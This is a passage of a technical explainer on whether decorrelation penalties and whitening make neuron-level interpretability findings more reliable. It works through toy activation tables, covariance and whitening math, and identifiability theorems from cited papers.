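# Does decorrelating hidden units make neuron-level interpretability more reliable?

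## Hidden units, correlation and what makes a unit's label reliable

Neuron-level interpretability is the attempt to explain an artificial neural network by explaining its hidden units, the individual numbers the network computes between its input and its answer. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to dogs, or to past-tense verbs, can hope to read part of the network's computation directly. But when units in the same layer rise and fall together, a finding about one may apply equally to the others. Decorrelation methods are designed to remove this overlap, either by adding a penalty to the training objective or by transforming a layer's output until its units no longer correlate. Whether they make findings about single units more reliable depends a good deal on which of several senses of "reliable" is meant.

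### A network small enough to check by hand

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the sum to get its activation for that input. A common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Many researchers call units "neurons". In image networks, which apply each set of weights across the whole picture, they usually count the whole resulting channel as one unit.

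Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, reason with six animal photographs and an imaginary unit that is active only for pets. Call it unit A, and add two invented companions, B and C, to make a layer of three. Their activations are:

| | Dog | Cat | Another dog | Bear | Monkey | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
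| Unit C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit correlation measures how closely two units' activations move together across many inputs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, use the standard formula:

correlation(A, B) = average of [(A − mean of A) × (B − mean of B)] ÷ (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B)

The numerator is the covariance. For A and B, the covariance is 1/6 and the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.47, so the correlation is about 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between A and C is exactly zero. Doubling every activation of B would change the covariance but not the correlation, which is why Li and colleagues prefer correlation for comparing units whose activations differ in scale.

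The correlation depends on the photographs as well as on the units. Without the bear, A and B would respond identically to every photograph in the set, and their correlation would be 1.

### Labelling, probing and ablation

Researchers do three main things with a unit. The simplest is to label it. They run a collection of inputs (the probing dataset) through the network, pick out the inputs that activate the unit most, and name what those inputs have in common. People or software can do the naming. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the process for images that annotators had marked up pixel by pixel. The method keeps the locations where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, then compares that region with the region each concept occupies. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover between them. The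 best-scoring concept becomes the label if its IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes most such methods as choosing, from a list of candidate concepts, the one whose presence is most similar to the unit's activation on the probing dataset. The choice therefore depends on how similarity is measured, as the pet unit shows.

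| Candidate label for unit A | Share of active photographs that show it | Share of its photographs that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who looks only at the photographs that activate the unit is in effect using the first column of scores, where "animal", which is too broad, scores as high as "pet". In the second column, "dog" and "cat" also score as high as "pet", though they are too narrow. Only IoU gives "pet" the highest score.

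Probing starts from the concept instead. The researcher collects inputs with and without it, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers often read a large weight as a sign that the unit matters for the concept. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, point out that the resulting ranking of units depends on how the probe's weights are penalized during training. An L1 penalty is based on the weights' absolute values and tends to leave only a few units with nonzero weights. An L2 penalty is based on their squares, which spreads weight across units that behave alike. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limit the number of units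 a probe can use, to as few as one.

Unlike labelling and probing, ablation tests whether a unit affects the network's behaviour. The researcher holds the unit at zero or another fixed value, runs the network again and looks for a change in its answers or error.

### Units, directions and mixtures

A concept here is a property of the input that a person could name. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, and a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Unit A is monosemantic if "pet" counts as a single concept, which is debatable, while unit C is polysemantic because it fires for a cat and a flamingo. Monosemanticity is hard to prove. Gurnee and colleagues note that a unit may also respond to something so rare that no random sample of inputs would reveal it.

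Selectivity measures how much more strongly a unit responds to a concept than to other inputs. One common version is the unit's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. For "pet", this gives 1 for unit A, 0.67 for unit B and 0 for unit C, even though C fires for the cat.

Networks don't have to store a concept in a single unit. They can also store it in a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. A single unit is the direction in which all weights but one are zero. In the example, adding the activations of A and C gives totals of 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the six inputs. Only the cat's total is 2, so the direction A + C detects cats perfectly here, even though no single unit in the layer is a cat detector.

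Axis alignment is the degree to which concepts lie along single units rather than mixed directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation basis-aligned when every concept's direction has exactly one non-zero weight, and partially basis-aligned when each has only a few. They also explain why to expect alignment. If a layer feeds straight into further linear operations, any invertible linear transformation of its units can be undone in the next layer's weights, giving a network with identical outputs but entirely different units. It therefore makes little sense to ask what one unit in such a layer means. A function like the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which breaks this freedom and can lead training to favour the units over other directions. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, and they stress that this makes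 alignment possible but does not guarantee it.

Superposition is a stronger obstacle. A layer in superposition represents more concepts than it has units, using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of five concepts in a layer of two units, with directions arranged like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an input that contains one concept at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable for the network if the concepts rarely occur together. But a person cannot label each unit with a single concept, because five concepts share the two units and at least one unit must be polysemantic.

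Units can be polysemantic without superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a layer that has as many units as concepts, where the units are polysemantic because the concepts' directions do not line up with them. A suitable change of axes would give each concept its own unit in such a layer, which is impossible under superposition.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

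Someone who calls a finding about a unit reliable may mean that the label describes the unit's full behaviour. Oikarinen and colleagues say that, by this standard, a reader can tell from a good label which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Labels based on a unit's top inputs can fail this test badly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in the language model BERT whose top sentences followed a different pattern in each dataset. In questions from Quora, they were about what various songs mean. In Wikipedia, they were about dated events, and in novels, they were about people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set suggests a label that does not fit the other two.

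Another requirement is that the same units are selected again when the data or the random seed changes. To test whether changing the data matters, a researcher redraws the training examples at random, repeats the selection and compares the sets of chosen units. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) uses Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. If one run picks A and C and the next picks B and C, the similarity is one third. The paper distinguishes detection, in which some small set of units predicts the behaviour, from localisation, in which those particular units are where the signal is located. Detection can be good even when localisation is poor.

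Retraining a network with a different seed, the starting point for the random numbers used in training, produces a new network whose unit 17 has no special relation to the old unit 17. Researchers therefore match each unit to the one it correlates with most in the other network. In a large layer, some unit will correlate fairly well by chance, so *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) subtracts the highest correlation found in a randomly rotated copy of the other layer. The difference, called the excess correlation, measures the resemblance that is specific to the units and would not appear along arbitrary directions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) counts a unit as universal when its excess correlation is above 0.5, a conventional but arbitrary cutoff.

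"Reliable" can also mean that the unit affects the output. A probe may detect a concept in a unit that the rest of the network doesn't use, and Sajjad and colleagues observe that researchers have studied what networks encode far more than what they use. Ablating a unit gives evidence about whether the network uses it, especially when the researcher compares the effect with that of ablating random units from the same layer. But it doesn't show that the unit's label is correct. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a unit labeled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. Ablating that unit could well change the diagnosis, but a clinician who trusted the label would be wrong about why it changed.

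In the most demanding sense of reliability, failing to find a unit for a concept means that the model does not represent the concept, or does not use it. But a search can fail even when the concept is present. The concept may lie along a direction, like "cat" in the example. Gurnee and colleagues warn that when a one-unit probe does badly and a many-unit probe does well, the concept may be in superposition, or it may simply be a compound of several others that each have a unit. The list of candidate labels may also omit whatever the unit responds to, a limit that Bau and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Ablation can also give false negatives, because later components that are normally inactive sometimes compensate when an earlier one is removed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) lists this among the field's known pitfalls.

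### The case for decorrelation

Correlated units are a problem because, if two of them carry the same signal, we can't tell which one to credit. If we again leave the bear out of the example, A and B agree on every remaining photograph. A linear probe for "pet" that gives A the weight *a* and B the weight *b* then computes *a* × A + *b* × B, which equals (*a* + *b*) × A. Only the sum of the weights matters, so the pairs 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 0.5 and 0.5 all give the same predictions. An L1 penalty is the same for each pair, so which unit gets picked depends on accidents of the data or the fitting procedure. Cavus and colleagues attribute the non-unique selection of units in large models to this weakness. An L2 penalty is smallest for the even split, so the probe credits both units, whichever of them the network relies on.

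Ablation is also unreliable when units are redundant, meaning that more than one carries the same information. Suppose that the output layer adds A and B and answers "pet" whenever the total exceeds 0.5. Zeroing either unit alone changes no answer, because the other is still there. A researcher who tests units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, though the network cannot recognise a pet without at least one of them.

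Removing the overlap should remove much of this ambiguity. When all the units in a layer are uncorrelated, each unit's weight in a least-squares linear probe equals its covariance with the concept divided by its variance, whatever other units the probe includes. No weighted sum of the other units predicts its activation, so there is no near-copy that could be selected in its place or mask the effect of ablating it. A training penalty that pushes the correlations between units towards zero should therefore make each unit's role easier to identify.

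However, a unit can be uncorrelated with all the others and still respond to a mixture of concepts. In a layer with only units A and C, their correlation is exactly zero, but C still fires for cats and flamingos.

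## What decorrelation penalties and whitening compute

Decorrelation methods use only the network's activations. The researcher runs a set of inputs through the network and records the activations in a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. A penalty or a whitening transformation then reduces the correlations between columns. Neither uses a list of concepts, so neither can favour a unit like A, which responds to pets, over a unit like C, which responds to cats and flamingos.

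### The DeCov penalty

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, proposed a penalty called DeCov. For one hidden layer, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of N training inputs through the network and record every unit's activation on each.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting each unit's mean over the batch.
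3. Average the products of the centred activations for every pair of units i and j to get their covariance, C_ij. Together these numbers form the covariance matrix C, whose diagonal holds each unit's variance.
4. Square the entries of C, add up those off the diagonal, and halve the total.

In symbols:

DeCov = ½ × (‖C‖² − ‖diag(C)‖²)

Here ‖C‖ is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries of C. Cogswell and colleagues subtract the diagonal, which holds the variances, because they saw no reason to keep each unit's range small. Each pair of units appears twice in C, so halving leaves one squared covariance per pair. Training then minimises the task error plus DeCov times a weight that the researcher chooses.

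Take two concepts, A and B (the letters now stand for concepts, not for the units in the animal example). They are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Unit 1 outputs A and unit 2 outputs A + B. A batch with one input of each kind gives:

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centred | Unit 2, centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
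| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The covariance equals the average product, 1/4. The variances are 1/4 and 1/2, so the correlation is about 0.71. The DeCov penalty is ½ × (1/16 + 1/16) = 1/16.

Cogswell and colleagues also derive how the penalty acts on a single activation. For a given input, the pressure on unit i is proportional to the sum, over the other units j, of C_ij times the amount by which unit j's activation on that input exceeds its mean. In the example, this pushes unit 1 down when both concepts are present, up when neither is, and has no effect on the other two inputs. A small step in that direction takes a little of A away from unit 2, which brings it closer to B alone. But the same step gives unit 1, which was a perfect detector of A, a small negative weight on B, because the formula has no term that distinguishes the clean unit from the mixed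 one. In a real network, training on the task may or may not counteract the change to unit 1.

DeCov's inventors built it to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to do far better on its training examples than on new ones. They had noticed that overfitting and the covariance between units both fell with more training data, and also with Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. They wanted to know whether reducing the covariance directly would help.

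Cogswell and colleagues applied the DeCov penalty to a layer of 64 units in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Test accuracy rose from 75.24% to 79.72%, and the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 24.77 points to 9.06. Dropout alone reached 77.45% with a gap of 21.65 points. On CIFAR-100, which has more categories, Dropout alone did better than DeCov alone, with 43.55% against 40.34%. Apart from some pictures of the weights in a small autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), the experiments measured only accuracy and error. They provide evidence about generalisation, but Cogswell and colleagues did not label, probe or ablate any units.

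### Shrinking the activations

Halving both units' activations on every input reduces the covariance from 1/4 to 1/16 and the DeCov penalty from 1/16 to 1/256, but leaves the correlation at 0.71. Multiplying a layer's activations by *s* multiplies the penalty by *s* to the fourth power, so a tenfold reduction in scale cuts the penalty by a factor of 10,000.

A ReLU network can halve a layer's activations without changing its outputs by halving the weights and biases that feed the layer and doubling the weights that lead out of it. Each unit still ranks inputs in the same order, and it is just as unclear which unit to credit. This rescaling lowers the DeCov penalty but leaves the correlations between units unchanged, so a falling DeCov curve is not evidence that units have become less correlated.

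Cogswell and colleagues acknowledge that setting all of the layer's weights to zero would minimise the penalty. They also checked whether an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights could explain their results, and on CIFAR-10 the best setting barely helped, reaching 75.29% accuracy. This is decent evidence that DeCov's effect on accuracy doesn't come only from shrinking the weights. But they measure "correlation" by covariance throughout, which depends on the scale of the activations, so we can't tell how far the scale-free correlation fell. In one of their plots, the total covariance reaches tens of millions without Dropout and no more than a few hundred thousand with it, and some of that difference could be due to scale.

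*Disentangled Activations in Deep Networks* penalizes the absolute value of each covariance instead of its square. In the example, the pair contributes 1/4 before the halving and 1/16 after it, so shrinking the activations still reduces the penalty, but by a smaller factor than with the square. More importantly, the slope of a square approaches zero as the covariance does, while the slope of an absolute value does not, so this penalty keeps pushing small covariances until they reach zero. L1 and L2 penalties on a probe's weights differ in the same way.

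Standardising the units first removes the incentive to shrink. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, does this in a study of grokking, the delayed jump from memorising training examples to generalising. He centres each unit's activations over the batch and normalises them, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix R. The penalty is then:

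0.002 × mean of the squared entries of R, with the diagonal set to zero

The squared correlation in the example is 0.5 both before and after the halving. No correlation can exceed 1, so the whole term cannot exceed 0.002, whereas DeCov has no upper limit and grows with the number of units. A penalty weight that works for one formula is therefore a poor guide to choosing a weight for the other.

Another way to block shrinking is to penalise variances that differ from 1. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) does this for a latent code, the compressed description of its data that a generative model learns. The method pulls the code's covariance matrix towards the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Halving the activations would move the diagonal away from its target, so the network gains much less from doing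 so.

Two papers could report different amounts of correlation for the same layer and both be correct, because they define it differently. *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) treats covariance and correlation as separate properties of a layer and, for ReLU units, calculates both from positive activations only. If that means keeping only the inputs on which both units are active, units 1 and 2 in the example have a covariance of zero instead of 1/4, because unit 1 outputs 1 on both remaining inputs.

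### PCA and ZCA whitening

Whitening replaces a layer's units with weighted sums of those units, chosen so that every new unit has a variance of 1 and no two correlate. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write this as z = Wx, where x holds the original activations, z the new ones and W the weights. W whitens the data when WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation, which is roughly what batch normalisation does, also gives variances of 1 but leaves the correlations unchanged.

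The two common methods begin by factoring the covariance matrix as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the eigenvectors, perpendicular directions along which the activations do not correlate. The diagonal of Λ lists the eigenvalues, which are the variances along those directions. Then:

PCA whitening: W = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

ZCA whitening: W = Σ^(−1/2) = U Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

PCA whitening projects the activations onto each eigenvector of their covariance matrix and divides by the standard deviation along it. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates the result back to the original axes. Kessy and colleagues prove that, among all whitening transformations, ZCA gives the smallest total squared distance between the old and new activations. PCA instead concentrates as much of the original variation as possible in the first few new units. Someone who has already labelled a layer's units would prefer ZCA because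 each new unit still resembles its old counterpart.

The covariance matrix in the example has eigenvalues of about 0.65 and 0.10. Leaving out constants, these are three ways to whiten the two units:

| Transformation | New unit 1 | New unit 2 | Correlation of each with its old counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.70A + 1.05B | −1.05A + 1.70B | 0.85 and 0.23 |
| ZCA | 1.79A − 0.89B | 0.89A + 1.79B | 0.89 and 0.95 |
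| Double unit 1; double the difference between unit 2 and unit 1 | 2A | 2B | 1 and 0.71 |

In all three cases the new units have variance 1 and zero correlation. But ZCA turns unit 1 from a detector of A into a mixture of A and B, and PCA mixes both units. Only the last transformation separates the concepts, and I chose it knowing what the concepts were.

Kessy and colleagues explain that any rotation of whitened data is still white, so there are infinitely many whitening matrices, and the covariance matrix alone doesn't determine which one to use. Concept whitening, covered with the whitening experiments below, uses labelled examples to choose among the rotations.

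Whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary. In the example, it multiplies the low-variance direction by about 3.2, which is harmless. But if two units are nearly copies of each other, the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, and whitening greatly amplifies the tiny differences between them, including noise. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020) adds a small constant to each eigenvalue before inverting it. This keeps the arithmetic stable and limits how much the weak directions are amplified, but the result is only approximately white.

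A network's activations also change throughout training, so a transformation calculated early on soon stops whitening them. *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation* (2024) describes an earlier method that periodically measures the correlations in every layer and computes a new ZCA transformation. The method then adjusts the layer's weights to cancel the effect on the network's output, which requires a matrix inverse. Correlations can return between these updates. The paper's own method learns the decorrelating transformation at every training step, alongside the task, and avoids the inverse.

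### Three quantities called correlation

A decorrelation penalty compares units by their activations across inputs. Some papers instead compare inputs by the activation patterns they produce across all the units, and others compare the units' incoming weights. All three can be called correlation, but reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others.

In the animal photographs, correlations between columns (units) can differ greatly from correlations between rows (photographs). Units A and C have a correlation of zero across the six photographs. The two dogs produce identical activations across the three units, so their correlation is 1, while a dog and the flamingo produce opposite patterns and have a correlation of −1. Pushing the correlation between inputs towards zero would mean giving the two dogs different patterns, which someone looking for a dog detector would not want. Leon measures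 the two kinds of similarity separately. He treats a high correlation between units as redundancy, but a large overlap between the sets of units active for two inputs of the same class as a sign of organisation.

Rodríguez et al. (2017), in *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations*, propose OrthoReg, which decorrelates weight vectors instead of activations. They argue that this suits convolutional image networks, where the number of weights stays constant while the size of the activation maps varies. But decorrelated weights don't guarantee decorrelated activations. If one unit copies the brightness of a pixel and another copies that of its neighbour, their weight vectors have no overlap, yet their activations are almost identical because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Weight overlap and activation correlation agree for units 1 and 2 above only because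 A and B are independent and have the same variance.

Papers do not always distinguish penalties on activations from penalties on parameters. *Reducing duplicate filters in neural networks* lists DeCov with OrthoReg among losses that "penalize the correlation of neural network parameters", although DeCov is calculated from activations.

### Batches smaller than the layer

Training estimates the covariance matrix from a batch, which often has fewer inputs than the layer has units. Leon's network has 1,000 hidden units, and in one of his two tasks it trains on batches of 32 inputs. Each batch therefore provides 32,000 activations for estimating 499,500 pairwise covariances.

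Many of those estimates will be wrong by chance, so the penalty's effect on each unit depends partly on which inputs happened to be in the batch. For two unrelated units, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.18 in a batch of 32 and by about 0.07 in a batch of 200, the size Leon uses for his other task. After centring, a batch of N inputs can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions, so at most N − 1 active units can be mutually uncorrelated within it. With 32 inputs, that is 31 units out of 1,000, so part of the penalty can't be removed unless units stop varying.

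Averaging over many batches helps correct the direction in which the penalty pushes the network, but some error remains because the square of a noisy estimate is, on average, larger than the square of the true value. For two independent units, the expected DeCov term should be zero but is roughly the product of their variances divided by the batch size N. The network can reduce this excess by shrinking its activations, and smaller batches strengthen that incentive.

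Having too few inputs affects whitening more directly, because whitening requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix. With 32 inputs and 1,000 units, at least 969 of the matrix's eigenvalues are exactly zero, so it has no inverse. The researcher must add a constant to the eigenvalues, drop the directions with zero variance, or collect more inputs.

However, a penalty can still lower correlations when small batches make its estimate very noisy. Leon's network combines the decorrelation penalty with six other mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience, and he tests different combinations of them. On the task with batches of 32, with homeostasis (a mechanism that regulates how often each unit fires) switched off and the other five on, adding the penalty lowered the average absolute correlation between units from 0.260 to 0.118. In a comparable pair of runs on the other task, with all 200 training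 inputs in one batch, the correlation fell only from 0.139 to 0.137. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute that contrast to batch size.

### Dependence that covariance misses

Hidden units can be strongly dependent even when their covariance is exactly zero. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) gives an example in which one variable completely determines another, yet their covariance is zero. For hidden units, suppose unit X outputs 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and unit Y outputs 1 when X outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. As X increases, Y rises and then falls by the same amount, so the two trends cancel and the covariance is zero. But X's activation still determines Y's, so ablating Y would not remove the information it carried.

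Covariance also compares units two at a time. Suppose concepts A and B are independent and each is present half the time. One unit outputs A, another outputs B, and a third outputs 1 when exactly one of the two concepts is present. Each pair of units is independent, and therefore uncorrelated, but any two units together determine the third. A later layer could exploit this dependence, but a linear probe could not. Cogswell and colleagues contrast their penalty with predictability minimisation, an older and more demanding approach that aims to make each unit unpredictable from all the others in its layer combined.

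Some penalties target broader kinds of dependence than covariance. *Geometric Disentanglement for Generative Latent Shape Models* (2019) compares a covariance penalty with one on total correlation, which measures all dependence, including non-linear dependence. Both penalties act between groups of variables in a model's latent code, not between single hidden units. In tests on handwritten digits, strengthening the total-correlation penalty also reduced covariance substantially, though less effectively than penalising covariance directly, and it soon made the model worse at reconstructing its inputs. The covariance penalty did less to reduce total correlation.

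## Theory: uncorrelated units can still mix concepts

Even perfect decorrelation would not determine what each unit responds to. As Kessy and colleagues noted, whitened activations stay white under any rotation, but the rotated units generally respond to different things than the original units do.

### Rotating whitened activations

The proof is short. Let z be a layer's whitened activations, whose covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. Multiply them by a rotation matrix Q to get new activations Qz. Every rotation matrix satisfies QQᵀ = I, so:

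Cov(Qz) = Q Cov(z) Qᵀ = Q I Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I

The rotated units still have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. This holds for every rotation, so any score calculated from the covariance matrix is the same for all of them, and DeCov is zero for each one. If one rotation gives each concept its own unit, nearly all the others mix the concepts.

The concepts A and B from the DeCov example, independent and each present half the time, are enough to show this. One layer has units that output A and B, and another has units that output A + B and A − B:

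| A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The covariance of A and B is zero because they are independent. The covariance of A + B and A − B is the variance of A minus the variance of B, which is also zero. Both layers therefore have a DeCov penalty of zero, but only the first is monosemantic. The task loss may also be the same for both, because a later layer can recover A by adding the two mixed units and halving the result.

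The mixed units are uncorrelated but not independent, because A − B must be 0 whenever A + B is 0 or 2. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of remaining dependence. A common version whitens the data and then searches for the rotation that makes the outputs as independent as possible, which here recovers A and B. A decorrelation penalty removes the correlations but doesn't search for that rotation.

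*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) reviews the limits of ICA. ICA provably recovers the original variables from linear mixtures if those variables are not Gaussian. Rotating independent Gaussian variables of equal variance gives another set of independent variables, so independence can't identify the original ones. Nonlinear mixtures have no such guarantee without further assumptions, and the relation between a photograph's pixels and the concepts in it is nonlinear.

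The activation function can also favour single units over other directions, as Elhage and colleagues argued for functions like the ReLU that act on each unit separately. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this by training small autoencoders with an activation function whose preferred directions did not coincide with the units. After training, activations clustered along or opposite those directions rather than along the units. Bird left out regularisation and normalisation, and put no activation function directly before the layer he analysed, so the clustering must have come from what the earlier layers learned. This is good evidence that ordinary activation functions pull representations towards single units. But activations can cluster around a unit without that unit standing for one concept. Bau and colleagues' rotation test on trained vision networks, covered below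 with other training changes, bears more directly on concepts.

### Charging for activity

Two extra rules separate A and B in the example. The first is that no activation may be negative, as with a ReLU. The second is a cost equal to each unit's mean squared activation, added up over the layer, which this literature calls energy. A − B is sometimes −1, so it needs an offset of 1 to satisfy the first rule. Dividing the mixed units by √2 gives them the same variances as A and B, for a fair comparison:

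| Unit | Neither | B only | A only | Both | Variance | Mean squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (A + B)/√2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (A − B + 1)/√2 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The activation penalty is 1 for the monosemantic layer and 1.5 for the mixed layer. Mean squared activation is the variance plus the square of the mean, so the whole difference comes from the higher means of the mixed units. Smaller rotations have a smaller penalty, but it is always above 1. For a rotation by an angle θ, the penalty is 1 + ½ |sin 2θ|, which is already 1.17 at 10 degrees.

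The nonnegativity constraint and the activity penalty work only in combination. If activations could be negative, each unit could have a mean of zero, and every rotation would have the same penalty of 0.5. Without the activity penalty, the offset that keeps activations nonnegative would go unpenalized.

Whittington and colleagues prove a general version for independent concepts that share a variance σ² and range from −a to a. They assume that each unit is a weighted sum of concepts plus an offset, and they hold the units' total variance at a constant C. With the smallest offsets that keep activations non-negative:

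energy = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² × Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|

M_jk is unit j's weight on concept k, and the sum runs over all units and all pairs of different concepts k and l. The first term is constant. The second term is zero only when no unit has more than one non-zero weight, so the total is smallest in layers where each unit responds to at most one concept.

Even with the variance fixed, a layer can reach the minimum by encoding just one concept. A second theorem ensures that the layer keeps every concept by requiring a linear readout, with weights of a fixed total size, to reproduce the data exactly. The theorem also requires the data to mix the concepts along perpendicular directions of equal length.

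Whittington and colleagues later corrected this second theorem because the published version did not assume that activations depend linearly on the concepts. Their counterexample has two concepts, A and B, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and four units. Let u = (A + B)/√2 and v = (A − B)/√2. The units output the positive parts of u, −u, v and −v. Every unit mixes A and B, yet the layer's energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear layer with readout weights of the same size. Splitting A and B themselves into positive and negative parts also gives an energy of 2/3, so mixed and unmixed units tie again. ReLU units are well suited to such splits, so this is a serious gap for ordinary networks.

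The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. In linear networks trained on mixtures of six independent variables, units separated the variables only when training combined a non-negativity constraint with penalties on both activity and weights. ReLU networks with five hidden layers separated the variables in every hidden layer when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only in the later layers when the mixtures were nonlinear.

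The energy penalty does not discourage duplicate units. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, produce the same output and incur the same total penalty. Those copies correlate perfectly, so a decorrelation penalty would discourage them. When concepts are independent, decorrelation does not discourage units from mixing them, but the energy penalty does.

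### As many units as latent variables

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, extend this line of work to classifiers that start from nonlinear inputs. Their theory describes the data by latent variables, the underlying quantities that generate each input, which play the role of concepts here. An invertible nonlinear function turns the latent variables into an input. The network turns the input into activations, and a final linear layer turns those into class probabilities. Their theorem on single units, published in October 2026, assumes that:

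- the layer has exactly as many units as there are latent variables, and the class probabilities depend on all of them;
- latent variables are never negative, and within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions, whose rates depend on the class;
- all classes are equally common, and multiplying a class's rates together gives the same number for every class;
- activations are never negative, and their total variance within classes has a fixed average;
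- training finds the lowest possible classification loss and, among the networks that achieve it, one with the lowest mean squared activation.

Under these conditions each unit equals one latent variable times a positive constant, and each latent variable has exactly one unit.

The proof starts from the class probabilities. The true log-odds between any two classes are linear in the latent variables, and the network's log-odds are linear in its activations. When the two match, the activations must themselves be a linear function of the latent variables, h = Az, where the matrix A is invertible because units and latent variables are equal in number. Activations can't be negative for any allowed input, so A has no negative entries. The energy then works out as:

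energy = 2C + 2 × Σ A_ji A_jk × (average over classes of r_i r_k)

C is the fixed within-class variance, r_i is the mean of latent variable i in a given class, and the sum covers every unit j and every pair of different latent variables. No term can be negative, so the minimum is 2C, which is reached only when each unit has a single non-zero weight. Since A is invertible, no two units can share a latent variable.

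The hardest condition to meet is that the layer has as many units as the data have latent variables. If the layer has spare units, its activations can vary in directions that the final layer ignores, and the classification loss does not constrain this variation. The counterexample to Whittington and colleagues' original theorem relied on such variation. If the layer has too few units, Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network is generally not even linear in the latent variables. Engineers choose a layer's width without knowing how many latent variables their data have. Zhou and Klindt also call the existence of a true sparse generating process the largest gap in their framework.

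The theorem does not require uncorrelated units, and sometimes it rules them out. With two latent variables, the rates multiply to the same number in every class, so a class with a higher mean for one has a lower mean for the other. Across the whole dataset, the two variables are therefore negatively correlated, and so are the two units that represent them perfectly. A decorrelation penalty would push the network away from this arrangement, which is the best one under the theorem.

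Zhou and Klindt test the result on synthetic data with five latent variables. They pair each unit with a latent variable and average the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect alignment. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the score was 0.994. Without it, only three of ten runs passed 0.90 within a million training steps, so training can fail to find the arrangement even where it is optimal according to the theorem. Moderate dependence between latent variables within a class lowered the score only slightly, to 0.968. Negative latent values lowered it much more, to 0.770 when the sign of a latent variable was flipped with 10% probability and to 0.049 with 50% probability. With weight decay, allowing negative activations had little effect (0.968), which the theorem does not explain.

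### Concepts that occur together

Concepts in real data are often correlated. For example, photographs of dogs probably include a leash more often than other photographs do. Suppose concepts A and B are both present in 40% of inputs, both absent in 40%, and each present alone in 10%. Their correlation is 0.6.

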